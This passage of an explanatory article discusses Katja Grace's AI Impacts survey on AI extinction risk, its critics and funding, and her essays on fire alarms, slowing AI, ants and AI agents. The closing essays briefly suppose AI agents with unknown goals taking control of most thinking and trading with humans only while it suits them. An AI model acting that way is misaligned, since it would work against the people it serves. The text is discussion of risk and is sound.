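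Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do. Grace concedes part of this. The questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and the headlines claimed more than the survey measured. Some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind, and she suspects that the share for literal extinction is low.

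People worried about AI may also have been more likely to answer. But the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the later questions. Grace's best evidence against this bias comes from respondents who had thought very little or a little about the effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction, and their median answer was also 5%.

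This does not deal with people like Dietterich, who stayed away because they disliked the survey. From a tiny informal poll, Grace guesses that they might be 10% of non-respondents, and says this would have little effect. A rough calculation narrowly supports her. In the survey, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Suppose that about 1,700 of the 17,000 non-respondents stayed away on principle, that all of them would have answered below 5%, and that everyone else resembles the respondents. The share at 5% or more then falls to 53%, which leaves the median unchanged. Objectors would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents to pull the median below 5%. Two of the poll's twelve answers mentioned such motives, and twelve answers are too few to distinguish 10% from 16%. But the objectors probably would not all have answered below 5%.

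Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she had, but seniority made little difference to the answers about extinction. She also noted that the six venues included no AI ethics conferences. Adding four venues in 2023 barely changed the results, but none of them specialises in ethics, so this criticism still stands.

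A harder problem is whether people mean 5% when they write it. A forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues showed one group examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked it to answer in the form "1 in X". That group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, this has happened only once, and that someone who thought the risk was tiny would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. These are fair points, but an effect that large is worth testing on AI researchers, and a future survey could easily do so.

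Some critics pointed to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave $345,000 for the 2023 survey, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. In her FAQ, she argues that funding for this work is easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone. This seems inconsistent with the AI Impacts donations page, which asked for support because the project was not fully funded through 2023. More convincingly, she argues that the team spent about $100,000 paying respondents to make the sample less biased, which would be strange if they wanted a biased result.

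### Staff, funding and recognition

AI Impacts has always been small. *December 2022 updates and fundraising* (Stewart and Grace, 2022) reported that it grew from two full-time staff to seven during 2022, after more than 250 people applied for jobs there. In October 2023, the month of the big survey, AI Impacts listed four full-time staff besides Grace: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. An undated staff page from Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, names Weinstein-Raun as acting director of AI Impacts.

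By late November 2026, AI Impacts listed only one researcher, Grace, and two support staff. The four other researchers had moved to its list of past contributors, which also includes Christiano. No public explanation for the change has come to light, though money is an obvious guess.

AI Impacts' known funding is modest for work that attracted so much attention. By July 2022, it had received more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than $180,000 from Open Philanthropy, and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's page *AI Impacts*. Another version of that page adds $250,000 from the Future Fund, which the January 2024 version leaves out.

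Grace lists three honours on the *Media* page of her website. Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, ranked the paper on the 2016 survey as the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017 and counted 137 news stories about it. Vox included her in its Future Perfect 50 in 2023, and TIME put her on its AI list in 2024. She told TIME that she does not enjoy running the survey but keeps doing it because people who judge the field by the loudest few researchers on Twitter get quite a different picture of what AI researchers think.

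## Three blogs and the arguments made there

Grace has written three blogs, Meteuphoric, Worldly Positions and World Spirit Sock Puppet, whose exact starting dates are unclear. Meteuphoric was running by March 2010, when she posted *SIA doomsday* there. A short notice on another site, *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric*, linked to it at a WordPress address. There she makes arguments on subjects from anthropic reasoning to ethics and social behaviour. Worldly Positions, which she kept on Tumblr, is looser. The old posts she recommends from it include one on Minecraft and the ego, and another that moves from warmth and coldness to the sincerity of old advertisements. World Spirit Sock Puppet came later, and Hear This Idea calls it her main blog.

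Her Substack newsletter, "world spirit sock stack", now combines the blogs, with separate tabs for Meteuphoric and Worldly Positions. Grace imported the Tumblr archive because it was hard to read without logging in. Substack also published her unfinished drafts, which alarmed her, though she said they contained nothing much worse than bad poetry. In 2024 and 2025 she posted there about debt, *Twin Peaks*, the contents of her Facebook feed, and blaming people for the company they keep. Her posts on AI often appear in several places. The one about ants, for example, appeared on World Spirit Sock Puppet and then on the AI Impacts blog and LessWrong.

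Four of her essays on AI show how she argues. In three of them, she checks the accuracy of a comparison that people worried about AI often repeat.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level AI). He thought an alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. He relied on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley piped smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups, but someone did so in only three groups out of eight. Yudkowsky thought that no development in AI would overcome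 this reluctance to act, so people should act without waiting for one.

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) replies that fire alarms do not work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm rang as well, and participants sitting with calm actors still stayed in the room. This is weak evidence, since two calm companions are a reason to think there is no danger, as Grace admits in a footnote. In a fire at a Manchester Woolworths in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. When alarms do get people outside, she thinks it is because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, and give cautious people a reason they can cite for leaving. In a university dormitory, anyone who stays also gets in trouble with the authorities.

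Most of these effects come in degrees, so Grace expects concern to build gradually. In a possible fire, for example, one person asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another gets up to look, and each reaction makes the next easier. She thinks worry about early genetic engineering grew in roughly this way. People can respond to evidence about AI as it comes in, while taking into account the pressure to seem calm.

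She then questions whether that pressure is about fear. If people stay in the room because they are ashamed of looking afraid, it should be harder to leave after announcing that you are an unreasonably cautious person. Grace suspects it would be easier, because people would then know you are not asking them to follow. She also finds it hard to wear a cape in public, or to let a gap build up in an airport queue so that everyone can move less often, and neither involves fear. She therefore prefers a broader word, "groupstruck", for anyone hampered by being watched. Her evidence is mostly introspection, but several of her sixteen remedies would be easy to try. People could discuss a risk in pairs before a large meeting, or write rules for emergencies in advance, when caution is not embarrassing. They could also cite evidence that does not depend on their own judgement, such as the AI Impacts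 surveys.

One objection is that the rarity of fire alarms is itself the problem, because groups without a shared signal respond too late. Grace lists Covid among the risks that drew plenty of caution without an alarm, but some readers saw the pandemic as proof that gradual concern is not enough. Her essay contains a partial answer, which is that people can build alarms by choosing measurable thresholds for AI and agreeing beforehand on what to do when it reaches them. But she says in a footnote that she expects coordinated action on AI to come too late, which concedes much of Yudkowsky's practical point. He would still have individuals act because no signal is coming, while she would have them look harder at the evidence they already have.

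### Slowing down AI

In late 2022 Grace complained, in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), that people who feared extinction would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good super-AI, yet dismissed slowing AI down as unrealistic. She counts many things as slowing down, including lower funding, moving researchers to safer projects, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong reason to think them safe. She tentatively guesses that some such efforts would be good, but mainly argues that they deserve serious thought.

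Grace disputes the common assumption that if a technology is valuable, someone will build it. She lists technologies that she thinks concern about safety or ethics has held back, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Different countries have often reached similar rules without a treaty. These examples show that restraint is fairly common, but few of the technologies offered as much military and commercial advantage as AI does. Nuclear weapons come closest on her list, and several countries built them anyway.

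The usual reply is that if one country slows down, a less careful one will win the race. Grace tests this with three games in which two players each decide whether to build. In the first, a player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes the other's 10 units. In the second, building by either player destroys everything, so both lose 10 units. In the third, building destroys everything half the time. The table gives the average payoff to one player, "you".

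| Who builds | Arms race | Certain doom | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever your rival does, you do better to build in the arms race and to hold off if doom is certain. If the chance of doom is 50%, your best move is to copy your rival, so two players who trust each other can both hold off. Grace concludes that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race.

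She warns that the numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. If the probability of doom is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive whenever p is below 45%. At the 5–10% that AI researchers typically give, her game is an ordinary arms race. However, she sets the loss from destruction at only ten times the cost of building. If the loss were 1,000 times the cost, building alone would be worthwhile only when p is below about 0.9%.

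Raising the stakes does not strengthen the case for restraint if your rival is going to build regardless, because the world then faces the same danger whether or not you join in. Joining in is still the better choice unless p is above 90%. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can reach an understanding. Grace thinks people give up on this too easily. She points out that if the United States would slow down if it did not fear China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and she found corresponding with them much like dealing with Americans.

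In a more detailed model, each side can divide its effort between safety and speed. In one example, your rival puts everything into speed. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, which presumably leaves an 86% chance of a very good one. A rival with a safe AI would still spoil the future 5% of the time. If you work only on safety, you are certain to lose the race, but your research gets your rival halfway to a safe AI. The chance of a very good future is then around 90%, so you do better by losing. This depends on the rival using your research, because otherwise you would have given up the race without making the rival's AI any safer.

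Grace also answers the worry that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends who work at AI companies. The researcher Steven Byrnes had predicted that such a campaign would fail and make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replies that most AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and many of them think AI might destroy it. She adds that even if advocacy by the AI safety community did look like betrayal, plenty of people outside that community could campaign instead.

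She says less about the argument that delay could make AI more dangerous. If researchers stop while computer hardware keeps improving, progress may be abrupt when they start again, leaving less time to notice problems. Safety research may also be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, in which case it would be better to slow down then. Grace finds these arguments plausible, says they could go either way, and does not try to settle them, which is the biggest gap in the essay. She points out that a one-year delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years to improve its chances, but that is a weak argument for slowing down now if a year gained later would help much more.

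### Ants and "new guys"

Grace also tests the case for being concerned at all in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 post on the AI Impacts blog ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). A shorter essay from January 2023 examines a common retort to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them, which is that we don't trade with ants. The implication is that ants are too weak to have anything we need.

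Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and repairing small cracks. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, so she supposes they might work for $5. She estimates from the time a colony takes to strip a carcass that it could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. Her figures are not very consistent, since a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day must gather far more than 70 grams. But if the colony has fewer than a million ants, or ants eat less than she assumes, they would be even cheaper to hire.

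We can't force ants to do this work, because all we can do to them is kill them or take their food. Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. Even a message as simple as "leave the house and we won't poison you" would benefit both sides. An AI could talk to us, so comparing humans to ants fails on the most important point.

She considers the objection that an AI might find our concepts too crude for conversation, and answers that a useful bargain needs very few concepts. A harder problem is that ants can do things we cannot, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. Grace accepts this, but says it might happen well after AI becomes powerful. That would only postpone the problem. Humans also need land, food and energy, and an AI that did not care about us would keep trading only while our work was worth more to it than those resources. Her essay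 shows that the ant comparison is a bad argument for expecting extinction, but it gives little reason to expect trade to protect us for long.

In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, Grace (2026) asks why AI is more worrying than earlier technologies. She gives two reasons, each with two parts. The first is that AI industrialises thinking. Nearly all useful thought has come from human brains, so the supply has grown slowly, and it has been spread fairly evenly because everyone is born with one brain. The head of a large company may direct a million times as much thought as an ordinary person, but employees still use some of their own thought to work out what is going on and look after their interests. With AI, thought becomes cheap and plentiful, and a few owners could have vastly more than everyone else.

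The second reason is "new guys", her gender-neutral name for agents, which act on goals of their own. Until now, the only new agents powerful enough to matter have been human babies, who arrive slowly and have a lot in common with the people already here. AI agents could appear in enormous numbers, and nobody knows their values very well. Grace expects companies to make them anyway, because an agent is worth more than a tool that a person has to operate.

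She thinks that probably none of the four changes would threaten extinction by itself, and that a flood of cheap thinking alone would be "actively great". The danger comes from having them all at once, since the new agents would probably end up controlling most of the new thinking. This division of the problem is helpful, but the post moves too quickly at the end. Grace goes from saying that we do not know what AI agents value to concluding that their values will not be good for humanity, and she needs some reason to think that unknown values are likely to be bad. It is not enough that most possible goals would leave no room for people, because companies do not pick goals at random. Grace based the short post on a talk she gave in 2023 and also published it on the AI Impacts blog.

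### Reception

The essay on slowing down AI spread most widely. In 2023 Vox published two related articles by Sigal Samuel, "The case for slowing down AI" and "Katja Grace wants you to stop thinking of AI as an arms race". Grace lists both on her *Media* page, with the first also under coverage of the 2022 survey, so that article probably drew on the survey as well as the essay.

On LessWrong, users vote each year on the best posts of an earlier year. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the essay came fourth out of 5,330 posts published in 2022, and *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* came 18th. These rankings are a good sign that she reached the people she was criticising. Yudkowsky wrote the top two posts, and her essay cites both for the view that holding back would gain only a year or two. The ants essay came 41st of 6,264 in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.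 *Beyond fire alarms* is not among the 149 posts in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, perhaps because it is about 15,000 words long.
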